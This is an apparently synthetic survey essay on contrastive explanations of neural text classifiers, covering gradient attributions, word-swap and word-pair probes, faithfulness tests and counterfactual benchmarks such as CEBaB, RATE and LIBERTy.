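# Contrastive explanations of neural text models, and whether word pairs reveal what a network represents

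## What a contrastive explanation is, and what would make it faithful

A contrastive explanation is an account of why one thing happened rather than another. For a neural text model, the target is the label or word that the model produced, and the foil is an alternative that it could have produced. Researchers build such explanations to debug models, look for bias and learn what goes on inside a network. Many of their methods rely on pairs of opposite words, such as "good" and "bad". Researchers hope that the difference between the two words in a network's output or internal numbers corresponds to their difference in meaning, but they disagree about how often it does.

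### From a film review to a label

A sentiment classifier is a neural network that labels film reviews, such as "The plot is thin, but the acting is wonderful", as positive or negative. Such classifiers are accurate; the one Ross, Marasović and Peters (2020) trained in *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MICE)* labelled 95.9% of its test reviews correctly.

Suppose the classifier labels this review positive. Software first splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up each token's embedding, a long list of numbers. The network passes these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer recomputes every token's list using the other tokens' lists, so after a few layers the numbers for "wonderful" can also reflect "acting" and the "but" before it. A token's list at a given layer is called a hidden state. At the top layer, a single hidden state, h, represents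 the whole review.

Jacovi, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability*, write the rest as one line:

f(x) = W · enc(x) = W · h

Here x is the text, enc is the whole stack of layers, and W is a table with one row of weights for each label. To get a label's logit, or raw score, the model multiplies that label's row by h, entry by entry, and adds up the products. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, and the model predicts the label with the highest logit.

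Suppose, for example, that h has only two entries, (2, 1), and that the row for "positive" is (1, 1) and the row for "negative" is (1, 0). The logits are then 3 and 2, and softmax gives "positive" a probability of about 73%. The first entry of h supplies two thirds of the winning logit, but it also adds 2 to the losing logit, so it cannot explain why the label was positive rather than negative. The difference comes entirely from the second entry, which adds 1 to the "positive" logit and nothing to the "negative" one.

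A gradient measures how fast an output changes as one of the numbers it depends on changes and the others stay fixed. In the toy example, the positive logit rises by 1 for each unit added to either entry of h, so its gradient is (1, 1). The gap between the two logits has the gradient (0, 1). In a real network, the software carries this calculation back through all the layers to the embeddings, which gives a slope for every number in the embedding of each word in the review. These slopes are reliable only for small changes.

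### Why P rather than Q

The idea of explaining by contrast comes from philosophy. Oxygen and a spark both cause a fire, but people normally cite only the spark. Peter Lipton, in *Making a Difference*, argues that such choices depend on the alternative the questioner has in mind. When there is a famine in India, a peasant may blame the drought, while a World Health Organization official may blame the government's failure to store food. Both can be right, because the drought explains why the famine came this year rather than in some other year, and the failure to store food explains why it struck India rather than some other country.

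Lipton requires an explanation of "why P rather than Q" to cite a cause of P that has no counterpart in the case of Q. Smith's untreated syphilis explains why Smith rather than Jones has paresis (a late effect of the disease), but only if Jones did not have syphilis too. The philosopher David Lewis had proposed a looser test that accepts any cause of P that would not have been a cause of Q. By that test, an invitation from Monash University explains why Lewis went there rather than to Oxford. Lipton objects that the invitation would still pass the test if Oxford had also invited him, even though it would not then explain why he chose Monash.

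The rule resembles John Stuart Mill's method of difference, in which an experimenter looks for a cause among the differences between two cases that are otherwise alike. Lipton admits that the rule works smoothly only where two actual cases exist. This is a problem for text classifiers, because "why positive rather than negative?" concerns one review and one run of the network. He writes that the ideal experiment would compare a case with itself in a world where the effect is missing. Nobody can do this with a patient, but anyone who has a classifier's network can come close by running it again on the same review with one word changed. Lipton also leaves open what to cite when several differences work together or against each other, as they usually do in a text. In this review, "thin" and "wonderful" presumably pull in opposite directions.

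Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, brought this literature to computer scientists. He surveyed more than 250 publications and concluded that people ask why P happened rather than Q, even when they leave Q unsaid. "Because she was hot" is a good answer to why Elizabeth opened the door rather than leaving it closed, but a poor answer to why she opened it rather than turning on the air conditioning, because being hot is a reason to do either. Contrast also makes explaining easier. To explain why a program labels a picture "beetle" rather than "spider", it is enough to mention the six legs and leave out the wings and eyes.

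Not everyone accepts the general claim that explanations are contrastive. Shan, in *Contrastivism and Non-Contrastivism in Scientific Explanation*, describes one camp that holds that all scientific explanations are contrastive and another that holds that none are. There is also only modest evidence that people want contrastive explanations from machines. Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, studied software agents that act on explicit beliefs, desires and intentions. An agent asked why it fetched its own staff card on the way to get coffee would list six factors, but only two if asked why it fetched its own card rather than a colleague's. In a study with human subjects, he found some evidence that they preferred the contrastive answers and trusted the system more. He found no clear benefit from giving explanations at all, and in some situations a full explanation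 did worse than none.

A contrastive explanation explains why a model chose the target rather than the foil. For example, a review might be labeled "positive" rather than "negative" because "wonderful" raised the score for "positive" relative to "negative" by more than "thin" lowered it. This is easy to confuse with a counterfactual explanation, which describes a change that would have produced the foil, such as replacing "wonderful" with "wooden" to make the label negative. Adding "I walked out after ten minutes" might also flip the label, but that wouldn't show which words of the original review made it positive.

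The literature uses "contrastive" and "counterfactual" inconsistently. Ross and colleagues use "contrastive explanations" for edits that flip a label, and *ReasonX* (2026) uses the term for inputs that resemble the original but have a different predicted outcome. Miller (2018), in *Contrastive Explanation*, complained that most work on "why not" questions in AI gives counterfactual answers without explicitly using the difference between the two outcomes. His example is a program that labels a picture "crow" rather than "magpie". Beak and feathers are a bad explanation because magpies have them too. These shared features play the same role as the first entry of h in the toy classifier.

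### Word highlights

The most common explanation of a text classifier is a word highlight, a score for each input word that states how much the word contributed to the output. A basic way to compute one is gradient times input. For each number xᵢ in a word's embedding and an output score S, such as the positive logit, the formula is

contribution of xᵢ = xᵢ × ∂S/∂xᵢ

and the word's score is the sum over its numbers. If "wonderful" had the embedding (0.5, 2) and the slopes were (0.2, 0.6), its score would be 0.1 + 1.2 = 1.3.

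*Not Just A Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) describes gradient times input as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input went to zero. The score of 1.3 for "wonderful" therefore means that blanking out the word should lower the positive logit by about 1.3. *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (2023) writes the approximation as f(x) = f(0) + Σᵢ xᵢ × ∂f/∂xᵢ. The estimate is exact only if the network is linear, and real networks are not. Shrikumar and colleagues give the example of a tiny network whose two inputs both equal −1 and whose output is 0.1. Moving both inputs to zero would raise the output to 0.5, but both gradients at −1 are zero because the unit between the inputs and the output is switched off. Gradient times input therefore assigns no importance to either input, even though together they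 change the output.

Layer-wise relevance propagation, a related method, distributes the output score backwards, layer by layer, until every input has a share. The same paper proves that the method reduces to gradient times input when all the network's units are piecewise linear and the calculation includes their bias terms.

Neither method is contrastive as it stands, because a word that scores high for the target's logit may raise the foil's logit just as much. The contrastive form takes the gradient of the target's logit minus the foil's.

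A highlight also depends on choices that its colours do not show. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, lists five: the score being explained, what stays fixed, the output in question, the process that generates it, and which features may receive credit. A classifier is the simple case because it has one output and one set of inputs. A language model that translates "The dog is black" into French reads its own "Le chien est" before it writes "noir", so those three words can receive most of the credit. If the researcher restricts credit to the prompt, it goes to "black". Across 120 questions put to one language model, the model's own earlier words received 29% of the credit and the words of the question received 25%.

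### Three kinds of word-pair probe

A word-pair probe takes two contrasting words and reads off the difference they make. There are three places to do it.

| Probe | Example | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Swap a word in the input | Run the review with "wonderful", then with "dreadful" | A change in the logits or the label |
| Compare two possible outputs | After "The acting was", compare the model's probabilities for "wonderful" and "dreadful" | A preference for one word over the other |
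| Subtract two hidden states | Take the hidden state of "dreadful" from that of "wonderful" | A direction in the space of hidden states |

Swapping a word in the input is a real experiment because the rest of the text stays the same. Harding's *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* uses an invented example to show what people infer from such a swap. A model is given "The doctor told the patient she was unwell" and identifies the patient as unwell. When "he" replaces "she", it identifies the doctor instead. The swap alone shows that the pronoun affects the answer. It doesn't show what the network does with the pronoun in between, so it doesn't establish that the model represents the doctor as male, though people may be tempted to infer this.

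*The Missing Minimal Pair* (2026) compares outputs. It takes a concept C and two opposed features A and B, and converts the model's probabilities for "The C is A" and "The C is B" into a preference between 0 and 1. It computes comparable human scores from an older dataset in which 30 people listed features of things (that cucumbers are cool, for example), dividing the number who named one feature by the number who named either. The human scores cluster near 0 and 1, while the model's are spread much more evenly. Part of this difference comes from the human scores, because a feature that nobody happened to list counts as absent, and even a person would be unsure how to order the concepts from warm to cool.

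Hidden states are lists of numbers inside the network. Subtracting the one for "dreadful" from the one for "wonderful" gives a direction along which any other word can be placed. A single pair gives a noisy direction because the two words also differ in how common they are and which words they appear with. Researchers therefore average the differences over several pairs of antonyms to get a semantic axis. *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (2026) compares values from inside language models with human ratings of 360 words on 32 scales, each with opposite words at its ends.

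### Faithful and plausible

Most people shown a highlight on "wonderful" would accept it as the reason for the positive label. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its prediction. An explanation can have either property without the other. A program trained on human-written explanations will produce convincing ones, but they may have nothing to do with how the model works. A highlight on the comma would look absurd, but it would be faithful if the model had relied on the comma.

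They argue that human approval therefore cannot test faithfulness, because people who already knew how the model worked would not need the explanation. Better performance by users doesn't prove faithfulness either. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation and would make better decisions, although every highlight was arbitrary by design. The worst case they describe is a judge who relies on a predicted risk of reoffending and mistakes a plausible but unfaithful explanation for the real basis of the prediction.

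Tests of faithfulness have to interfere with the model or its input, for instance by deleting the highlighted words and checking whether the label changes. These tests also rely on assumptions, such as the assumption behind highlights that the parts of a text contribute independently, which is false for a phrase like "not wonderful". Jacovi and Goldberg describe this assumption without endorsing it. They also expect every method to fail on some inputs, because an explanation is an approximation and loses information. They advise treating faithfulness as a matter of degree and asking on which tasks and inputs a method is faithful enough.

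### Present, used, specific

The problem splits into three questions that experiments can answer. They apply to any claim to have found a meaning in a network, whether through a highlight, an edit or a direction.

Asking whether the meaning is present in the hidden states sets a low bar. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) reviews how philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists use the term "representation". In the weakest sense, a state represents anything it carries information about, so a person's heart rate represents excitement. A stricter sense requires the information to be in a format that later stages could use. The signals leaving the retina, for example, contain the identity of an object in view, but a simple linear readout can recover it only after much further processing. Researchers usually test for presence by training such a readout on hidden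 states.

*Does the model use it?* A network can contain information that doesn't affect its output. For example, a sentiment classifier's hidden states may well reveal a review's length even if the label doesn't depend on length. Testing whether the model uses the information requires changing the hidden state, either by removing it (ablation) or by adding a direction to it (steering), and checking whether the output changes as predicted. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) takes its standard from an experiment on the language model Claude Haiku 3.5. When the model named the capital of the state that contains Dallas, researchers found an internal feature that seemed to represent Texas. They suppressed it and put in one for California, and the model answered "Sacramento", as predicted. If the label "Texas" had been wrong, the swap would very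 likely not have produced that answer.

Besides information and use, Harding requires that a state be able to misrepresent the property. If hidden states represent sentiment, some errors should come from a state that represents a harsh review as kind, and correcting that state should correct the label. Correcting a wrong label this way would be stronger evidence of use than changing an output that was already right.

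Removing a sentiment direction may change many labels, but if removing a random direction changes as many, the effect is not specific to sentiment. Experiments therefore need controls, which run the same procedure on random or irrelevant material. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes a statistical control. The researcher applies the explanation method to many copies of the network with randomised weights and counts how many of the resulting explanations fit at least as well as the trained network's. The p-value is that count plus one, divided by the number of copies plus one. If 4 of 99 random networks do as well, the p-value is 5/100, or 0.05.

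Specificity also means that a result holds in other contexts. Šekrst and Geld point out that a name for an internal feature can predict very well when the feature will be active but describe something that only accompanies the real cause. Such a name may fail when the data change. For example, a direction found in film reviews could represent sentiment or the vocabulary of film critics, and only testing it on other kinds of text would distinguish the two.

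### Three views of what such explanations show

Some researchers hold that an explanation need only let an observer predict a model's behaviour, such as what the film classifier will do with edited reviews. They measure this by counterfactual simulatability. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) gives a predictor a question, the model's answer and a changed question, and has it guess the model's new answer, first without the explanation and then with it. Only the improvement counts, since a good predictor may do well without the explanation. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) treats success on this kind of test as a special case of faithfulness.

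So far, researchers have mostly used such tests on explanations written in sentences, with mixed results. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tested seven domains and found that language models' explanations of their own answers helped observers predict the models' answers. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) looked at mistakes and odd behaviour on open-ended prompts and found that the models' ordinary explanations did not help. Training the models to explain themselves improved weak observers' predictions but made strong observers' predictions worse, because the new explanations were specific, confident and often wrong.

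A more ambitious view is that word pairs locate real concepts inside the network. People who hold this view can accept every result about prediction and still want to know the mechanism, because an explanation based on a mere correlate predicts well only until the correlation breaks. Agreement between a semantic axis and human ratings is evidence that the concept is present in the network, but showing that the network uses it requires interventions like the one with Texas and California.

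Sceptics reply that word-level accounts mostly reflect the statistics of the training text, or the method that produced them. "Wonderful" appears in favourable reviews, so a network that had learned only which words occur together would still separate it from "dreadful". The objection to the method is easier to check, by testing the same antonyms on a network with random weights. If they yield an equally tidy scale, training cannot explain the scale.

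## Changing one word or one topic in the input

Swapping a word in a single sentence may give an unusual result, so researchers repeat the swap in many sentences and average the changes.

### The average effect of a swap

Let c₁, …, cₙ be contexts, each a text with one gap, and let S be the score of interest. For a sentiment classifier, S can be the positive logit minus the negative logit, so that it compares the target with the foil. The average effect of replacing word a with word b is then

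effect(a → b) = (1/n) × Σᵢ [S(cᵢ with b) − S(cᵢ with a)]

Here are three invented sentences with invented scores:

| Context | S with "cold" | S with "warm" | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The soup was ___ | −2.0 | 1.0 | +3.0 |
| The staff were ___ | −2.5 | 2.0 | +4.5 |
| The beer was ___ | 1.0 | −2.0 | −3.0 |

The average change is +1.5, so "warm" looks mildly more favourable than "cold", but this result depends on the contexts as well as on the two words. No sentence changed by close to 1.5, and the beer sentence changed in the opposite direction. If a second beer sentence with the same scores as the first replaced the staff sentence, the average would be −1.

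Many studies instead report the flip rate, the share of texts whose label changes. All three labels flip here, but the flip rate doesn't show that one flips in the opposite direction from the other two. It also misses changes in probability that leave the label the same, such as a fall in the probability of "positive" from 90% to 60%.

### Swaps chosen from a classifier's own features

A researcher usually picks the two words, but Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, took them from the features (entries of the hidden state) that their classifier relied on. The classifier was BERT, a 2018 language model, trained to label sentences from film reviews. The last layer normally gives some weight to every feature, which makes the layer hard to interpret.

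They left the rest of the network alone and fitted a new last layer with the elastic net, a standard statistical method that minimises

prediction error + λ × [(1 − α) × ½ Σⱼ βⱼ² + α × Σⱼ |βⱼ|]

where βⱼ is the weight on feature j, and α sets the balance between the two penalties. The penalty on absolute values pushes many weights to exactly zero, and a larger λ leaves fewer features in use. Accuracy fell only slightly, from 91.5% with the ordinary "dense" layer to 90.4% with the sparse one. The five heaviest features of the sparse layer reached 90.4% by themselves. The five heaviest features of the dense layer reached 53.1%, barely better than guessing, so anyone who inspected only those five would learn very little about how the dense layer classifies reviews.

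Wong and colleagues then summarised each feature with two word clouds, one of words that raise it and one of words that lower it. To flip a positive sentence, their program finds the features for which a word in the sentence is evidence for "positive", picks one at random, and replaces the word with a random word from that feature's opposite cloud. "A marvel like none you've seen" became "A failure like none you've seen", and its score fell from 0.73 to 0.31, where anything below 0.5 counts as negative.

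These swaps flipped 73.1% of the sparse layer's predictions, compared with 52.2% when Wong and colleagues applied the same procedure to the dense layer. This is good evidence that the sparse layer's features make it easier to find words that matter to its decisions, but weaker evidence that the features are needed at all. The negative word cloud in the paper contains "failure", "irritating", "lazy" and "disappointment", which would make almost any review more negative. Wong and colleagues don't report testing random negative words from a dictionary. If those words also flipped about 73% of the predictions, the word clouds would have added nothing.

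The word clouds were more informative about a classifier of toxic comments. Its developers had trained it to stop treating mentions of religions, nationalities and sexual identities as signs of toxicity. In the sparse version, such words made up 43% of the clouds for features that indicated a harmless comment. Wong and colleagues therefore added the word "christianity" to the end of toxic comments, and 74.4% of them flipped to non-toxic. With the original dense layer, 62.2% flipped, so the original model had the weakness too. It is less clear how much of the effect is due to religion. In the three examples they print, the toxicity score starts at 0.51 or 0.52 and ends between 0.45 and 0.49. A small change in score is enough to flip comments that close to the threshold, and adding an unrelated noun might have had the same effect.

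### Estimating thousands of swaps at once

Each swap requires another run of the network, so swapping words in tens of thousands of contexts takes a lot of compute. Kumar, Dixit and Shah (2021), in *Interpreting Text Classifiers by Learning Context-sensitive Influence of Words*, trained a second network, MOXIE, to estimate the results. In their example, a sentiment classifier labels "he played a homosexual character" as negative, but labels it positive if "straight" replaces "homosexual". They wanted to know whether this was an isolated case or a general pattern.

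MOXIE starts by hiding word i and running the classifier on the rest of the text, which gives a hidden state h′ᵢ. The hidden state for the full text, h, differs from h′ᵢ by whatever the word contributes in that context. MOXIE learns to predict this difference, rᵢ, from the text with the gap and the missing word. It then adds its prediction to h′ᵢ and applies the classifier's own last layer:

predicted scores = W · (h′ᵢ + rᵢ)

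A computer can process each context and each word separately, store the results, and then combine any word with any context in a short calculation, so nothing has to be processed twice. Comparing two words across the whole collection this way takes less than a second, about 450 times faster than running the classifier on every swap.

Kumar and colleagues tested how well MOXIE's estimates match the classifier, using RoBERTa, a later relative of BERT. They counted a review as correct only if MOXIE reproduced the classifier's label at every word position, which it did for 89.2% of the reviews. That is only 10.6 percentage points better than hiding each word and reading off the classifier's label, which succeeds for 78.6% because most reviews don't depend on any single word.

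A harder test is to predict which new words would flip a label. Kumar and colleagues substituted up to ten of MOXIE's most confident suggestions into each context. In the median context, 90% of them flipped the label. When they used all the suggestions, the median fell to about 63%.

The comparison of identity words used 29,885 adjective positions in film reviews. MOXIE predicted that the classifier would respond positively to "straight" and negatively to "lesbian" in 709 of them, and the reverse in only 18. Substituting the words into the 709 positions confirmed the positive label for "straight" in 65.2% of cases and the negative label for "lesbian" in 75.9%.

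Kumar and colleagues report these two figures separately, but the claim about the pair holds only for contexts counted in both. That is at least 41% of the contexts (65.2 + 75.9 − 100) and at most 65%, so between about 290 and 460 of the 709 contexts show the predicted contrast. This is still far more than 18, although the check doesn't measure how many opposite cases MOXIE missed. Among the 100 most confident predictions, the two figures were 67% and 90%. "Gay", "bisexual" and "transsexual" gave similar results. MOXIE is therefore useful for finding suspicious contexts quickly, but its raw counts are too high to use as measurements of bias.

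### What else changes with the word

MOXIE found no contexts with a bias against "queer", which Kumar and colleagues attribute to the word's additional meanings. "Straight" also has several meanings. In a film review, it may describe a character's sexuality or a comedy played without irony. Replacing "straight" with "lesbian" removes all of these meanings at once. Similar ambiguity arises when researchers subtract the hidden states of two words.

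One word may also be rarer than the other, and a network may respond differently to a rare word regardless of its meaning. Fluency is another difficulty. One of the contexts that MOXIE flagged as biased reads "almost every lesbian facet of production", which hardly makes sense, and a classifier trained on published reviews may have seen little text like it. A swap can also change the grammar, as when Wong and colleagues changed "Slick piece of cross-promotion" to "Hype piece of cross-promotion", replacing an adjective with a noun. The score fell from 0.73 to 0.34, and nobody can tell from this example how much of the fall came from the clumsy phrase.

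*Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) describes changing one word or topic in the input as a compound treatment, as in a drug trial where everyone who takes the drug also changes their diet. A researcher can change a patient's gender in a text by editing one label or every pronoun. If these edits have different effects, "the effect of gender" has no single value.

Their solution is to compare the swap with an edit that should make no difference. They gave 919 medical exam questions about patients to the language model DeepSeek-R1. The model changed its answer 14.9% of the time when they swapped the patient's gender, and 14.1% of the time when they instead paraphrased one sentence. The two rates are statistically indistinguishable, so the first is no evidence that the model is especially sensitive to gender.

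The size of a harmless edit affects how often the answer changes. For one medical question, paraphrases that changed 5% of the tokens flipped 6% of answers, while those that changed 60% flipped 14%. Yang and colleagues therefore compare each swap with paraphrases that change the same number of tokens. With this control, they repeated part of an earlier study, MedPerturb, which had reported that a patient's gender and writing style influenced models' advice. Only 5 of their 120 tests were significant, none of them for gender. All five concerned expressive language, such as added exclamations, in the smaller of two Llama models.

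Yang and colleagues checked whether a control this strict could detect any effect at all. They swapped the patient's gender and asked, "Is this patient male?" The two models changed their answers 87% and 96% of the time, far more often than after a paraphrase. The tests could still miss smaller effects, because those on MedPerturb used only 100 patient descriptions. A paraphrase may also accidentally change the medical meaning, so a real effect has to be larger to be detected. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this and advise against reading a null result as proof of no effect.

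Comparing flip rates also leaves out direction, as with the cold beer. Suppose that paraphrases flip 15% of answers at random, while a gender swap flips 15% and always to the woman's disadvantage. The rates are equal, but only the gender swap shows a bias. For this reason Yang and colleagues also measured direction, using short biographies of professors and nurses. The language model Qwen3-32B had to choose the person's profession, and the score was the logit for "professor" minus the logit for "nurse". They fitted

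Δᵢ = β × dᵢ + εᵢ

where Δᵢ is the score after the gender swap minus the score after the harmless edit, dᵢ is +1 for a swap to female and −1 for a swap to male, and εᵢ is the remaining error. Since dᵢ is always +1 or −1, β is the average effect of a swap to female, with the swaps to male counted in reverse.

Making a biography female lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5 units, a gender effect that remained after the control. But it rarely changed the answer, because the scores typically varied by 15 to 20 units from one biography to the next. The gender swap changed the answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than the paraphrase did.

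Another control is to shuffle the word pairs. In *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification*, El Kacemi, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026) used 38 pairs of antonyms related to warmth and competence while training a classifier of court cases, hoping to reduce stereotyping. Differences between demographic groups stayed the same, but the classifier's word highlights became less faithful. Shuffled pairs had the same effect, so the meaning of the antonyms could not have been the cause. This experiment concerned training, but the same check would work for word swaps. If mismatched words change the output as much as true opposites do, the opposition between the words doesn't explain the change.

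### From a word to a topic

People who want to understand a classifier often care more about a topic than about a single word. A restaurant owner might ask whether the food or the service led a model to give a review two stars. The owner can't find out by swapping a single word, because a reviewer may discuss the food in several sentences without using the word "food".

Abraham, D'Oosterlink and colleagues (2022) paid people to rewrite restaurant reviews for *CEBaB*. They gave each editor a real review and asked them to make one aspect (food, service, ambience or noise) positive or negative, or to remove any opinion about it, while leaving the rest alone. They expanded 2,299 original reviews into a collection of 15,089 texts. Five people judged each aspect of each text, and five people rated the whole text from one to five stars. In one invented example, "Excellent lobster and decor, but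 rude waiter" gets four stars, and replacing "excellent lobster" with "terrible lobster" lowers the rating to two.

Such pairs make it possible to define the causal effect of a concept on a classifier. Let x be a review, C a concept such as food quality, c its value in the review and c′ another value. Let u stand for everything else about the visit and the reviewer. The individual effect is

effect(x, c → c′) = E[f(X) | do(C = c′), U = u] − f(x)

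where f(x) is the list of scores or probabilities that the classifier gives to the labels, and E is the expected value over the reviews X that this diner might have written. The notation do(C = c′) means that someone sets the food quality to c′, rather than looking for reviews in which it already has that value. This matters because restaurants with good food may also have good service. A simple comparison of reviews that praise the food with reviews that criticise it would credit the food with some of the effect of the service.

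We can't observe what the same diner would have written about the same evening if the food had been worse, so Abraham and colleagues estimate the effect as f(x′) − f(x), where x is the original review and x′ is the rewritten one. Averaging this difference over many pairs gives the concept's overall effect. The average effect of a word swap is calculated the same way, but here a person may have rewritten half the text.

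They computed the average both for human ratings and for a BERT classifier that they had trained to predict the number of stars. These are the results for changing an aspect from negative to positive:

| Aspect | Change in human rating (stars) | Change in BERT's prediction (stars) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Food | 1.84 | 1.90 |
| Service | 0.98 | 1.42 |
| Ambience | 0.93 | 1.27 |
| Noise | 0.72 | 0.75 |

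Abraham and colleagues conclude that the classifier has captured the real effects. It ranks the four aspects in the same order as people do, and food and noise change its output by nearly the right amount. But the effect of service is about 45% too strong, and that of ambience is more than a third too strong.

In 99% of the rewritten reviews, most judges agreed that the edited aspect had the intended value. But some edits changed more than the intended aspect. One pair that counts as a change in ambience consists of "We hated our afternoon at Shorebreak!" and "We loved our afternoon at Shorebreak!", which differ in their verdict on the entire visit. In another pair, which should differ only in the service, one version has "quite" where the other has "quiet". The project also gave 176 editing tasks to two people each to see how much the editor mattered, and most of the resulting pairs differed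 by at most one star. A one-star difference is small compared with the effect of food, but about as large as the average effect of service.

### Scoring explanations against the effects

CEBaB's main purpose is to test explanation methods. A method predicts how the classifier's output will change if a review is rewritten to say, for example, that the food was bad. Abraham and colleagues compare this prediction with the actual change when they run the classifier on the rewritten review, and average the error over all pairs of original and rewritten reviews.

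They measure error in three ways. Suppose bad food changes the probabilities of "positive" and "negative" by (−0.6, +0.6), and a method predicts (−0.3, +0.3). The cosine distance, which depends only on direction, is 0. The difference in length, which depends only on size, is 0.42. The straight-line distance, which depends on both, is also 0.42. If the method had predicted (+0.6, −0.6), which is backwards, the difference in length would have been 0, but the cosine distance would have been 2, the worst possible value.

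The results for the five-star BERT classifier are below. Lower numbers are better.

| Method | How it estimates the effect | Direction error | Size error | Combined error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random | Subtracts two random sets of probabilities | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.94 |
| Matching | Runs the classifier on a different real review that has the desired aspects | 0.61 | 0.44 | 0.81 |
| CONEXP | Compares average outputs for reviews with different values of the concept | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.82 |
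| S-Learner | Fits a simple regression from the aspects to the classifier's outputs | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| TCAV | Measures the slope of the output along a direction for the concept | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| ConceptSHAP | Divides credit for the prediction among the concepts | 1.11 | 0.56 | 1.25 |
| CausaLM | Retrains the network to forget the concept | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.86 |
| INLP | Removes the concept from the hidden state | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.80 |

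Matching was meant as a simple baseline and doesn't examine the network's hidden states, but it did better than most of the other methods. INLP was slightly better than matching at predicting direction, but its estimates of size were worse than random. Its performance on direction also depended on the classifier. When Abraham and colleagues repeated the test on GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, INLP's direction error rose to 1.00, no better than chance.

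The comparison isn't entirely fair to the methods that use the network's internal representations. Matching and S-Learner receive the old and new values of the aspect, while TCAV and ConceptSHAP have no information about whether the food is getting better or worse, so it isn't surprising that they often get the direction wrong. INLP and CausaLM can only estimate the effect of removing the concept, and they weren't designed to handle a change from bad food to good food. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge these differences. Even so, someone who uses TCAV to explain how better food would change a rating faces the same limitation, and the scores show how badly the explanation can fail.

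### Replacing the human editors

Paying people to rewrite thousands of texts is expensive, so later researchers have used language models instead. They instruct the model to change one named attribute, whether or not the label changes, rather than using an automatic editor to search for any change that flips the label.

Language models make unrequested changes, however. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, found that GPT-4o corrected typing errors even when told to change only the requested attribute. They were studying reward models, which score a language model's answers during its training. To show the problem, they added typing errors to film reviews that began with a vowel and asked GPT-4o to make each review begin with a consonant. One review's reward rose from −7.6 to −5.6 after the rewrite. A direct comparison would suggest that starting with a vowel lowers the reward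 by two points.

Their solution is to rewrite the text twice. GPT-4o first changes the attribute and then changes it back, and the researchers compare the two rewritten versions:

effect = R(text rewritten twice) − R(text rewritten once)

Here R is the reward, and the original text has the attribute. In the example, the review that GPT-4o had changed back to begin with a vowel also scored −5.6. The estimated effect is therefore zero, as it should be, because both versions have lost their typing errors and the effect of correcting them cancels out.

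The double rewrite assumes that the unwanted changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite, and that their effects simply add to that of the attribute. It would fail if, for instance, GPT-4o made reviews longer when it turned them negative and shorter when it turned them positive. In a test on a sentiment classifier, Reber and colleagues chose samples in which long reviews were increasingly likely to be positive. A simple comparison of long and short reviews then made the classifier appear to favour length, while the double rewrite still showed almost no effect. On widely used reward models, the double rewrite also gave much smaller effects for length than simple comparisons had. Reber and colleagues suggest that these models' supposed preference for long answers may be mainly an artefact of how people measured it.

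*Walk the Talk?* (2025) applies CEBaB's individual effects to the explanations that language models give for their own answers. For a question that mentions two candidates, aged 54 and 26, it measures how much the model's answers change when the ages change, and compares this with how often the model's explanations mention age. If age has a large effect but the explanations rarely mention it, they are unfaithful. The size of the effect is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. This is never negative, so random sensitivity to wording can only increase it, and a paraphrase control like that of Yang and colleagues would be useful here too.

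### A benchmark with invented causes

Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERTy*, object that CEBaB has only short reviews and four concepts, and that an editor's idea of what a diner would have written is only a guess. They instead define the process that generates the texts. In one of their three datasets, the texts are personal statements by job applicants. A set of equations determines how gender, age and race influence education and work experience, and how these influence the applicant's quality. They draw values from the equations, with some random noise, and give them to GPT-4o along with a template for the structure and some invented facts about the writer. GPT-4o then writes a text of about 300 words.

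To produce the counterfactual, the researchers change one value, such as gender, and recalculate everything that depends on it. They keep the same noise, template and personal facts, and GPT-4o writes the text again. Because they wrote the equations, they know exactly what should change. Unlike a word swap, this method measures the effect of gender together with everything that follows from it in the equations. Changing the applicant's gender may also change her education and previous jobs, so a model that ignored gendered words completely could still show a large effect.

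The other two datasets concern illnesses described on a medical forum and the risk of violence against nurses. Toker and colleagues used all three to test eight explanation methods on five models. Three were smaller models they had trained for the task, and the other two were GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B, which answered without special training. Besides using CEBaB's error measures, they checked whether an explanation ranks the effects of two changes correctly. A perfect score on this test is 1, and random guessing should score about 0.5.

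| Method | Average error (0 is perfect) | Correct order (1 is perfect) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Matching, using hidden states from a network trained on the task | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| Matching, using predicted concepts | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| Rewriting by a language model | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Removing the concept from hidden states (illness data only) | 0.65 | 0.46 |

Matching again performs best, though now the strongest version uses a network's hidden states to find similar texts. Its error rose to 0.48 when the model being explained was GPT-4o. Rewriting did poorly, which is more surprising because earlier researchers had found that it beat matching on CEBaB. Toker and colleagues suggest that language models are good at imitating the human editors who wrote CEBaB's answers. If so, part of rewriting's earlier success came from resembling the human edits. In the new benchmark, the right answer depends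 on the invented equations, which a natural-looking edit may not follow. But this benchmark has its own bias, because it scores methods on how well they fit a world its designers made up.

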